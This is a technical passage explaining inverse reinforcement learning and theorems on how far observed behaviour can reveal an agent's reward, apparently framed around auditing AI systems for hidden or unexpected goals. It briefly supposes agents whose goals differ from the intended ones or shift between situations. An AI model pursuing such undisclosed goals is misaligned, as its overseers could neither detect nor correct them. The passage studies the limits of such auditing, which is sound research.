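A weighted sum of hand-picked features is inadequate for camera images or free text. Cevher shows that the causal-entropy method also works when a neural network computes the reward, with training adjusting the network until the model visits states and takes actions as often as the demonstrator does. A related family of methods trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from a learner's, while training the learner to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses this setup mainly to copy behaviour, while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) structures the discriminator so that a reward function can be extracted from it.

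IRL appealed to auditors because nobody could read a goal off a network's weights, but a reward that is itself a neural network has the same problem. *GRACE* ("Generating Rewards As CodE"; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model write the reward as a short Python program. The language model first drafts a set of programs from examples of expert and random behaviour. Each program takes a state and returns a number. A fitness score, borrowed from AIRL, measures how well a program gives high numbers to expert states and low numbers to the rest. The software selects programs, favouring fitter ones, shows the language model their code and the states they scored badly, asks for repairs, and keeps the best results. If necessary, it then trains an agent on the winning program and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes in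 the reward.

Many programs can separate the same examples. In the original corridor, a program that checks for the coin and one that checks for the last cell would score equally well, and GRACE would return whichever the language model happened to write. The language model's priors about the likely goal of a task therefore break the tie. Sapora and colleagues credit these "strong priors" for how few demonstrations the method needs. The priors are probably a good guide to tasks that people set, but it is less clear that they would work for a machine with an unexpected goal, because the language model would tend to write the expected one.

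Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three settings without describing the environments to it. In BabyAI, a set of maze tasks with instructions such as going to a red ball, eight expert runs per task were enough for GRACE to produce programs that ranked every expert state above every negative one, including on new examples. The researchers then trained agents on the inferred rewards and on the true reward.

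| BabyAI task | Success with true reward | With GRACE | With GAIL (2,000 expert runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Place an object between others | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Many tasks at once | 95% | 92% | 31% |

On the matching-door task, a program can sort the examples perfectly and still train an agent that succeeds less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. Sapora and colleagues generally attribute such gaps to poor shaping, meaning that the program recognises success but gives the agent too little guidance on the way there. On the two-door task, requesting more guidance fixed the problem. Sorting the examples is also an easy test, because the negative ones came from an untrained agent.

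In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, GRACE matched or beat GAIL and AIRL on two of four simulated bodies and was about level with the better of them on a third, the two-legged walker. On the most complicated body, the humanoid, its returns were about 5,800 to 5,900, against roughly 6,500 for both GAIL and AIRL with 200 demonstrations. Each reward took around 2,000 calls to a language model. The third setting was the clock application on an Android phone, with 8 to 12 human demonstrations each of setting a timer and of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The negative examples came from other applications, such as the calculator and the calendar. Here the language model could also discard demonstrated states it classed as irrelevant to the task, so the distinction between "timer set" and "clock open" may come partly from the language model rather than the demonstrations.

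Sapora and colleagues suspect that the humanoid's long lists of numbers were too much for the language model to reason about as text. They name large state spaces as the method's main limitation and concede that neural networks are better suited to raw input such as pixels.

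## Theorems on what complete observation of behaviour can determine

An auditor who has inferred "10 for the coin" needs to know whether some other reward would fit the record just as well. In the small corridor, four rewards fitted the same run, but the observer had only one run and had to guess how careful the agent was. Unlimited recordings and an exactly correct behavioural model would remove some of this ambiguity, and a few theorems describe exactly what would remain.

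### When ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns everything an observer would eventually see if the agent had that reward. For Ng and Russell's method, for example, f(R) is an optimal policy for R. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from this source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The function f therefore divides all reward functions into sets, and even unlimited data can only show which set contains the agent's reward.

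The observer wants the reward for some purpose, which Skalse and colleagues write as a second function g. It might return the best policy for a robot that is to do the same job. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

so that every reward in the set gives the same answer. For reproducing the demonstrator's performance, any of the weights that Abbeel and Ng's learner might find would do. An auditor has a harder question, such as what the agent will do in situations that nobody has recorded, and a set of rewards that agree on the first question may disagree on the second.

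Any ambiguity about the reward that remains given one object also remains given anything computed from it. If an observer could not tell two rewards apart with complete knowledge of an agent's Q-values, no algorithm could tell them apart from the agent's policy, which follows from the Q-values, or from any recording of the policy in action.

### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a change called potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state (0 to any state where the run ends), and shaping turns a reward R into

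R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. If each cell's potential in the small corridor is its own number, from 0 to 3, this adds 0.9 to the "end only" reward for a move right from cell 0, 0.8 from cell 1 and 0.7 from cell 2. It subtracts 1 for a move left from cell 1 and 0.3 for each step spent in cell 3. The new reward appears to favour moving right and mildly discourage staying at the end. Over a whole run, however, the potentials cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. For a straight run from cell 0 to cell 3, where the agent then stays, the discounted changes sum to 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 − 2.187 = 0. The total for every run from the same starting state s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the agent's options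 does not change.

For example, in the earlier five-cell corridor with the coin, multiplying the reward "10 for the coin" by 0.9 and then shaping it with a potential of 10 in every cell except the last gives "a penalty of 1 for every move".

Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose the floor is slippery, and a move right from cell 2 succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The reward could be 1 for trying, 2 only for succeeding, or 2 only for slipping. Each averages 1, so an agent that maximises expected reward treats them alike. Steps that cannot happen, such as a jump from cell 0 to cell 3, do not affect the average, so redistribution can give them any reward.

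Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. How the agent chooses determines which of these changes an observer can detect. A Boltzmann-rational agent is the noisy chooser of Bayesian IRL, and a maximum causal entropy agent uses soft values. For both, β (written α in Bayesian IRL) measures how closely the agent follows its values.

| The observer sees the full policy of an agent that is | Shaping changes the policy? | Redistribution changes it? | Positive scaling changes it? | Other changes to the reward that leave it the same |
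|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No | No | No | Any that keep the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | No | No | Yes | None |
| Maximum causal entropy, β known | No | No | Yes | None |

The last column makes the largest difference. For an optimal agent, Skalse and colleagues describe the full freedom as follows. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. Then choose rewards R₂ such that

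E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were best under the old reward and only for those. Ψ becomes the new value function, and the agent behaves as before. "End only", "end plus bonus" and the staircase differ from one another in this way. The all-zero reward does not belong with them here, because the theorem assumes that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, and an agent with no preferences would then wander about. Ng and Russell did not assume this, so they could not exclude it.

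A noisy agent's behaviour reveals more about its reward than a perfect agent's does, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on the reward. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent in cell 1 goes right 60% of the time under "end only", 50% under "end plus bonus" and 84% under the staircase. With enough runs, the observer can tell which of these rewards the agent has. The observer can also determine the scale of the reward, but only because β is known. If β were unknown, the observer couldn't distinguish stronger preferences from more careful choices, so scaling the reward would again be undetectable.

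Noise also makes the comparisons used in human feedback more informative. Suppose a person chooses between pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and the probability of each choice follows the same exponential formula. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited choices of this kind determine the reward for every possible step. Flawless choices would determine less, because they would show which stretch is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues note that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. The reward is also the person's, so comparisons can improve the training objective, but an auditor can't learn from them what the trained model pursues.

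Real observers see only runs, and an optimal agent may never visit some states. Suppose every run in the small corridor starts in cell 1, the last cell has a reward of 1, and cell 0 has a hidden reward of 0.85. From cell 1 the agent still goes right, because the next cell has a value of 9 and cell 0 has a value of only 8.5. If the agent started in cell 0, it would stay there forever. The recorded runs put an upper limit on the hidden reward, because a large enough reward would have made the agent go back to cell 0, but they don't determine where below that limit the reward lies.

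### A wall in the corridor

Now put a wall between cells 2 and 3 and start the agent in cell 0.

| Reward | Best behaviour without the wall | Best behaviour with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| End only (0, 0, 0, 1) | Go to cell 3 and stay | Anything: all actions are equally good |
| End plus bonus (0, 0.5, 0, 1) | Go to cell 3 and stay | Go to cell 1 and stay |
| Staircase (0, 1, 2, 3) | Go to cell 3 and stay | Go to cell 2 and stay |

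An engineer who wants a second agent for the open corridor can train it on any of the three rewards, but the choice matters for predicting or replacing the agent in the walled corridor. If the true reward is the staircase and the engineer trains the replacement on "end only", the replacement may stand in cell 0 forever and earn no staircase reward, whereas the original agent would earn 17.1.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example on a grid. An agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. The only reward might be at x, or there might also be a smaller reward at a second square y, which the agent passes through whenever y lies on a shortest path. After the experimenter moves some walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps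 away.

Shaping and scaling do not cause this trouble. The potentials cancel along every run, wherever the walls are, so two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same best policies in every environment with the same discount factor. They no longer cancel if the discount factor changes. For example, if the all-zero reward is shaped with the cell numbers for γ = 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.9 is still indifferent, but an agent with γ = 0.5 would go right to collect the potentials.

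For the noisy agents, whose policies leave less of the reward undetermined, the difficulty is redistribution. On the slippery floor, a move right from cell 2 succeeded half the time. A reward of +500 for success and −500 for a slip averages 0 there, so an observer cannot distinguish it from no reward at all. If someone dries the floor a little and the move succeeds 60% of the time, the same reward averages +100. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ at all in a new environment, then for any value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward there. Redistribution does not change Q-values, so the theorem covers every kind of data that could in principle be derived from them.

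The proof requires rewards that depend on the state the agent arrives in. If the reward can depend only on the present state and action, it cannot be redistributed across arrival states, so the theorem does not apply. An auditor may adopt that restriction, as much of the literature does, but cannot test it with recordings from one environment, because any reward that depends on the arrival state can be replaced by one that does not and produces the same behaviour.

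A further problem is that rewarding the coin and rewarding the right-hand end of the corridor give the same reward on every recorded state, so the recordings can't distinguish between them. Skalse and colleagues remark that when two environments have very different reachable states, the inferred reward in the second depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another.

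### Observing the agent in several environments

Behaviour in a second environment may determine parts of the reward that behaviour in the first does not. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out when two environments are enough to determine the reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned that condition into one that a computer can check.

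Both groups assume maximum causal entropy demonstrators and a reward that depends on state and action. For a single demonstrator with policy π, any choice of a value v(s) for each state gives exactly one reward that explains the behaviour:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ = 1/β. The observer therefore has one free number per state, or four in the small corridor. A second demonstrator with the same reward in a different environment has its own policy and its own values, and its formula must give the same r(s, a). In the small corridor this makes twelve equations, one for each cell and action, in eight unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always survives. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations leave no other, which means that their matrix has rank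 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the corridor that is 7.

The open corridor and the walled corridor together reach a rank of only 5. Comparing them reveals the difference between the agent's values for cells 3 and 2 but not the other differences, so the observer would also need a corridor with a wall between cells 0 and 1 and another with a wall between cells 1 and 2. Two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors would reach rank 7 in the open corridor alone, but an auditor with one trained system can usually change its surroundings more easily than its discount factor. If the auditor assumes that the reward depends only on the cell, a single noisy demonstrator in the open corridor is enough.

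The reward is easy to determine in worlds without much structure. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics for 18 states and five actions, and two environments satisfied the test in all 100 trials. On a grid of 100 squares, two environments with different amounts of random drift in the agent's movement were also enough. But they also prove that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward if the world contains an exogenous variable, one that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, an agent may greatly prefer sunny days, but it cannot change the weather, so the preference never affects its decisions.

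This sort of ambiguity is often harmless, and Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test to determine when it is. Every reward that fits the demonstrations in environments 1 and 2 will produce an optimal policy in environment 3 if and only if watching a demonstrator in environment 3 would add no information about the reward. In a grid with random wind, four demonstrators with different wind patterns gave all the information that any larger number could. The recovered reward was still wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced. In an economic model of a firm whose productivity varies by chance, two demonstrators gave a matrix of rank 552, when full identification required 799. The inferred reward still transferred to a much more volatile economy. When the researchers assumed that the firm's reward depends only on three known quantities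 (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

A preference about the weather is harmless only while the agent cannot affect the weather. If the agent later gains some influence over a variable that was exogenous in every recording, the new environment fails the second test, and the old recordings give no evidence of how the agent will use that influence.

### Choosing the experiments

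Amin and Singh ask what an observer could learn with complete control over the agent's world. Their "omnipotent experimenter" can give the agent's actions any consequences, as long as the set of states stays the same, and then sees the agent's optimal policy. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of units and zero point. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) produce the same choices in every possible environment, so there is no difference in the agent for an experiment to find. Experimental ambiguity comes from running the wrong experiments, and the omnipotent experimenter can remove it.

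The procedure has two stages and can be followed in the corridor.

1. Find the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs off the cells and rewires the corridor so that in each cell the agent can either stay for ever or switch to the partner cell. A staircase agent paired as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 goes to cells 1 and 3. A second experiment pairs the winners with each other and the losers with each other, which identifies cell 3 as the best and cell 0 as the worst.
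2. Place every other state on the scale between them. In cell 1 the agent can stay, or take a gamble that lands it for good in the best cell with probability p and in the worst with probability 1 − p. At p = ½ the staircase agent gambles, and at p = ¼ it stays, so the reward of cell 1 lies between a quarter and a half of the way up. Each further experiment halves the interval, until it closes in on ⅓.

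The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the error allowed. For a million states and an error of a thousandth, about fifty experiments are enough: at most 20 to find the best state, 20 to find the worst, and 10 halvings. That number is slightly misleading, because each experiment requires rebuilding a world of a million states and observing what the agent does in all of them.

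No experiment can rule out the constant reward. Amin and Singh handle this by defining the task so that their algorithm must recover the reward only if the agent has preferences, and may return anything if it has none. This leaves a gap for an auditor, because the algorithm will produce a reward function whether or not the agent has preferences.

Amin and Singh consider complete control unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only choose from a given list of environments. At each step, their method picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining possible rewards, and they prove that it needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They tested it in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid where one square was worth 10 and five squares were worth 1. When the Ng–Russell linear programme was applied to a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations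 of maze and settings got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring this closer to practice. Their observer sees sample runs from a noisy demonstrator instead of whole policies. The algorithm warms up by trying each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests each new demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward that affect behaviour in any available environment. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the shortfall of a policy trained on the inferred reward shrinks in every available environment in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. In any other environment, the shortfall has a second term, which depends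 on how far good behaviour there relies on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations do not reduce this term.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in ten small artificial environments of varying similarity, then trained policies for 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall in return.

| How the demonstrations were gathered and used | Largest shortfall in new environments |
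|---|---|
| Actively chosen environments, no warm-up | 0.126 |
| Actively chosen environments after a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment, behaviour copied directly | 0.200 |
| One environment, reward inferred | 0.244 |

The last two rows show that, with data from a single environment, the inferred reward carried over to new circumstances worse than plain copying did. This is a problem for the usual argument for IRL, which is that a goal should carry over better than a habit.

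In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, active selection without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal, the demonstrator wandered at random over the squares it could reach, which revealed that it valued them equally. The wall in the corridor likewise makes an agent that cares only about the end indifferent, which distinguishes it from the other two.

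The guarantees hold for small worlds with finitely many states, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a demonstrator whose noise level the observer knows. If the observer has the wrong noise level, this adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed ideal. Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work. A language model that works through web pages and other people's messages is far outside this setting.

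### What "perfect" IRL would be

Hubinger and colleagues introduced "perfect" IRL as the more formal way to define the behavioural objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that it was nowhere near formal, because it left open whether the agent is assumed to be optimal or may have biases, how the observer decides what counts as an action, and what happens when several rewards fit the training data equally well. A co-author conceded the point and said that they had not meant to call the definition more formal. The theorems above support the objection, because changing any of these choices changes the set of rewards the method returns.

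In the comments on Abram Demski's post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, proposed repairing the definition by exposing the agent to every environment that the laws of physics allow and keeping the objectives consistent with its behaviour in all of them. This is roughly Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter. Harris first took the result to be the agent's internal objective, reasoning that any other objective would conflict with its behaviour somewhere. He later reversed this view. A person may have happiness as a goal and still do things that make them unhappy, so an internal objective can conflict with its owner's behaviour. On the revised view, the experiment recovers the behavioural objective, and an internal objective is at most something the agent pursues coherently within some range of situations.

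The repair answers Shah's questions mostly by assumption. It assumes that the agent is optimal, that the states and actions are finite in number and the same in every environment, and that the experiments resolve every ambiguity except the choice of units and zero point. Harris himself listed the first two assumptions as technical caveats, but they exclude most systems that an auditor would want to examine. Assuming optimality is especially problematic because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if the agent's rationality is unknown, no number of environments will resolve the ambiguity.

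Another participant questioned whether anyone can move "the same agent" from one world to another, since agents are physically part of their surroundings. Harris replied that any boundary between an agent and its surroundings is arbitrary, but that without one there is no answer to whose objective is under discussion. Demski accepted that the boundary causes no difficulty during training, when engineers control both sides of it, but expected results that depend on it to be fragile elsewhere. Harris seems right that an auditor needs some boundary. It is fairly easy to draw for a trained network on a server, but harder once the system keeps notes, calls other programs and delegates work to copies of itself.

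Harris notes that after every possible test, the only reward consistent with all of an agent's behaviour may be a constant one. The agent may never pursue anything coherently, or it may pursue one goal coherently in one range of situations and a different goal in another. In the second case, no single revealed objective exists, although the agent may be quite capable of causing harm in either range. Amin and Singh's theorem does not cover this agent, because the theorem assumes one fixed reward behind all the experiments.

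### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Suppose an auditor does obtain a single reward function for the agent and wants to know how far it is from the intended one. Shaping can change the reward in every state without changing behaviour, so comparing the two functions state by state would be a mistake. Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), which ignore such differences and are calculated in three steps.

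1. Replace each reward by a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping or redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, work out its values V under the reward, and give each action the number E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes differences of scale. A standard form that is zero throughout stays as it is.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

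In the small corridor, with "always stay" as the fixed policy, a cell's value is ten times its reward. The standard form of a move is then nine times the reward of the cell the agent enters minus nine times the reward of the cell it leaves. On this version of the scale, 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 2 means they are exact opposites. "End only" is 0.61 from "end plus bonus" and 0.92 from the staircase, while "end plus bonus" and the staircase are 1.03 apart. All three rewards fit the same optimal behaviour, so these distances measure the ambiguity. They also depend on the environment. With the wall in place, the distance between "end plus bonus" and the staircase rises to 1.41.

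A small STARC distance between two rewards limits how much an agent that optimises one can lose under the other in the environment used to calculate the distance. This makes STARC useful in experiments, where researchers know the true reward and want to grade an IRL method's estimate of it. An auditor would need both the revealed objective and the intended objective as functions that assign a number to every step. Behaviour may leave the revealed objective ambiguous. The designers of a simple game can supply the intended objective, but nobody has written such a function for a helpful and honest chatbot, and the reward models that developers train on human feedback are only estimates of one.

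## Theorems on agents whose rationality is unknown

The theorems so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Nobody knows this about people, who forget, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. Many of these errors are systematic, so an observer who treats them as random noise will mistake a weakness for a preference. An observer can make the same mistake about a machine, such as the corridor agent that stops at the pit because it never learned to jump.

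### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner therefore contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of an agent is a pair (p, R), which is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's policy perfectly, so further observation would add no information.

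The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives proves this. An agent that always walks to the end of the corridor may therefore have a reward function that penalizes being there, if its planner is bad enough. Fixing the planner first does not help much, because any planner that can produce the policy will produce it from some reward function.

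The result still holds if the observer sees the agent in more environments. The state can include a label for the environment, which makes the agent's behaviour across all of them a single policy, and the theorem applies to that policy. Bayesian methods have the same problem, because the probability of the behaviour given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. The average cannot be calculated until the observer supplies those weights.

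The driver takes route A on 80 days out of 100 and route B on the other 20. The usual noisy model gave a difference in reward of 1.39 between the routes, but other planners give different values.

| Assumed planner | R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|
| Noisy reward-seeker: probability proportional to exp(R) | 1.39 |
| More careful reward-seeker: proportional to exp(2R) | 0.69 |
| Noisy reward-avoider: proportional to exp(−R) | −1.39 |
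| Creature of habit: A on 80% of days, whatever the rewards | Any number |

All four planners fit the hundred days equally well, and they make the same forecast for the next hundred.

Suppose a robot has to choose routes on the driver's behalf, and each route's reward lies between −1 and 1. If the robot always takes A, and the true rewards are −1 for A and 1 for B, it loses 2 on every trip, the largest loss possible. Tossing a coin limits the worst average loss to 1 per trip, and no other rule does better. The general version of this result uses regret, which is the return a policy gives up compared with the best policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for agents that see a corrupted reward, that for any policy some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to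 observing people, since behaviour alone rules out no reward function. The bound describes the worst case, and how probable that case is depends again on what the observer believes about planners.

### Three explanations that fit any agent

Three pairs are compatible with every deterministic policy. The pairs below are for the agent that goes right to cell 3 of the small corridor and stays there.

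| Planner | Reward | The agent according to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "go right, then stay" for every reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right in cells 0 to 2 and for staying in cell 3, 0 for any other action | Wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for those same actions, 0 for any other | Hates everything it does |

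Armstrong and Mindermann call these planner-reward pairs degenerate. The greedy planner's reward is the one that made the bottle cap optimal. Anyone can write such a reward for any system by copying the system's behaviour, and it implies that the agent never makes a mistake. The anti-greedy pair describes an agent that makes the worst possible choice at every step, and the recordings fit both pairs.

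No sensible person would offer any of the three explanations, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them using only what the recordings show about the agent.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann expected objectors to propose the same solution here, so they tested it. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

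1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward. That takes one short instruction, say a bits long, so no compatible pair can be more than a bits simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with another short instruction, say b bits long, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy" or "pay 1 if the action matches this policy". Each degenerate pair is therefore at most b bits more complex than the policy.
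3. It follows that the degenerate pairs lie within a + b bits of the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.

A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its description. If the true account of a person's biases and wishes takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate pair, the prior makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable.

A related result shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and adding them makes the description only slightly longer. The reward-seeking driver and the reward-avoiding driver are such a pair.

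Two parts of the argument are only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true planner and reward and every other pair takes a million characters, which would make the true pair the simplest by far. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or putting a minus sign in front of both, have short programs. Their propositions follow rigorously for any language that meets this condition. But they rely on intuition to judge how short is short enough, and they point out that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

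The claim that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative evidence. In one experiment on anchoring, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to state the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between individuals and within one individual over time, so a "reasonable" pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as about the behaviour. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

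This conjecture is the weakest step, and it may fail for some agents. The shortest description of a strong chess program's moves is probably "search for moves that lead to a win". A reward function that gives reward for each move the program makes would have to include that whole search to identify those moves, so the sensible explanation need not be longer than the degenerate one. Even then, the two explanations would be roughly tied on simplicity. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture.

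Other measures of simplicity do no better. A penalty on running time may count against the greedy pair, whose planner has to check every action against the policy, but it does not remove the indifferent pair, whose planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's still allows the greedy planner. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, but an explanation can meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest.

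### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about planners and rewards that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. One example is "People choose what they like more often than what they dislike." This assumption rules out the reward-avoiding driver in the table above and leaves the two reward-seekers. Almost everyone would accept it, but the hundred days of driving provide no evidence for it.

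IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, which is a much stronger claim of the same kind. This assumption fails when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the method counts each repetition as further evidence of a preference.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's biases from data, using a neural network to represent the planner. One approach trains the planner on tasks where the reward is already known. Another starts the planner close to rational and adjusts it to fit the demonstrator. Both get around the impossibility theorem by adding an assumption. The first assumes that a person's biases carry over from task to task, and the second assumes that people are not far from rational. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical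 difficulties.

A known bias can even be useful. Suppose an agent in the small corridor has the reward "end plus bonus" (0, 0.5, 0, 1) but looks only one step ahead. From cell 0 it moves to cell 1 and stays there for ever, because both neighbouring cells have lower rewards. An observer who assumes full foresight will conclude that the bonus is at least 0.9, nearly twice its true size. One who knows the agent is short-sighted will conclude only that the reward in cell 1 is at least as high as in the neighbouring cells, which is correct. A far-sighted agent would have walked past the bonus, and its behaviour would have been consistent with no bonus.

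Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied this in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), using simulated people with various biases from the psychological literature. Treating a biased person as merely noisy led to large errors in the inferred reward. But with the right model of the bias, an irrational person could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. The theorem shows that observers cannot infer that model from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

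### What the standard models tolerate

Even an observer with sensible assumptions will get some details wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the behavioural model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers an agent that follows a behavioural model g and an observer who assumes a different model f. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under f. The model f is robust to this error if every such reward function is close enough to the true one.

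"Close enough" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists all the tolerated errors for each standard model.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
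| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong value of β |

If the observer assumes optimality, each pattern of best actions corresponds to its own set of rewards, so any departure from the true pattern leads to the wrong set. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error. The inferred reward will have the right best policies even if the agent's mistakes follow a quite different pattern from the one the observer assumes, provided that the best action in each state is also the most frequent. A wrong β only rescales the reward, as when the driver's 1.39 became 0.69. The short-sighted agent in the corridor does not meet the condition, because its most frequent action in cell 1 is to stay, but the best action is to go right.

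These results assume that the discount factor and the dynamics of the environment are known. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that using the wrong discount factor can cause serious errors in the inferred reward.

In an environment with three states, an agent at the start can go to the last state directly or through the middle state. The direct route gives a reward of 0. On the longer route, the first step gives a reward of −37 and the second gives 40. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the longer route at −37 + 0.9 × 40 = −1, and if it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it takes that route about 27% of the time. The observer knows β but believes that the discount factor is 0.95. To explain the 27%, the observer needs a reward function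 under which the longer route is worth −1 at a discount factor of 0.95.

The true reward does not fit the data at a discount factor of 0.95, because it makes the longer route worth −37 + 38 = +1. If the observer keeps using 0.95, every reward that does fit ranks the routes in the opposite order from the true reward. Correcting the discount factor afterwards may not help. A gain of 37 followed by a loss of 40 also fits, since 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1. At the agent's real discount factor, this reward makes the longer route worth 37 − 36 = +1, so an assistant trained on it would take the longer route, which the agent avoids nearly three times out of four.

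Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5 on a version of the STARC scale where exact opposites are 1 apart. The theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the three in the table. It holds because shaping cancels out only at the right discount factor. In the example, an error of 0.05 multiplied by a payment of 40 turned −1 into +1. An error of 0.001 would need a payment of 2,000. A wrong belief about the dynamics causes the same problem through redistribution, as on the slippery floor.

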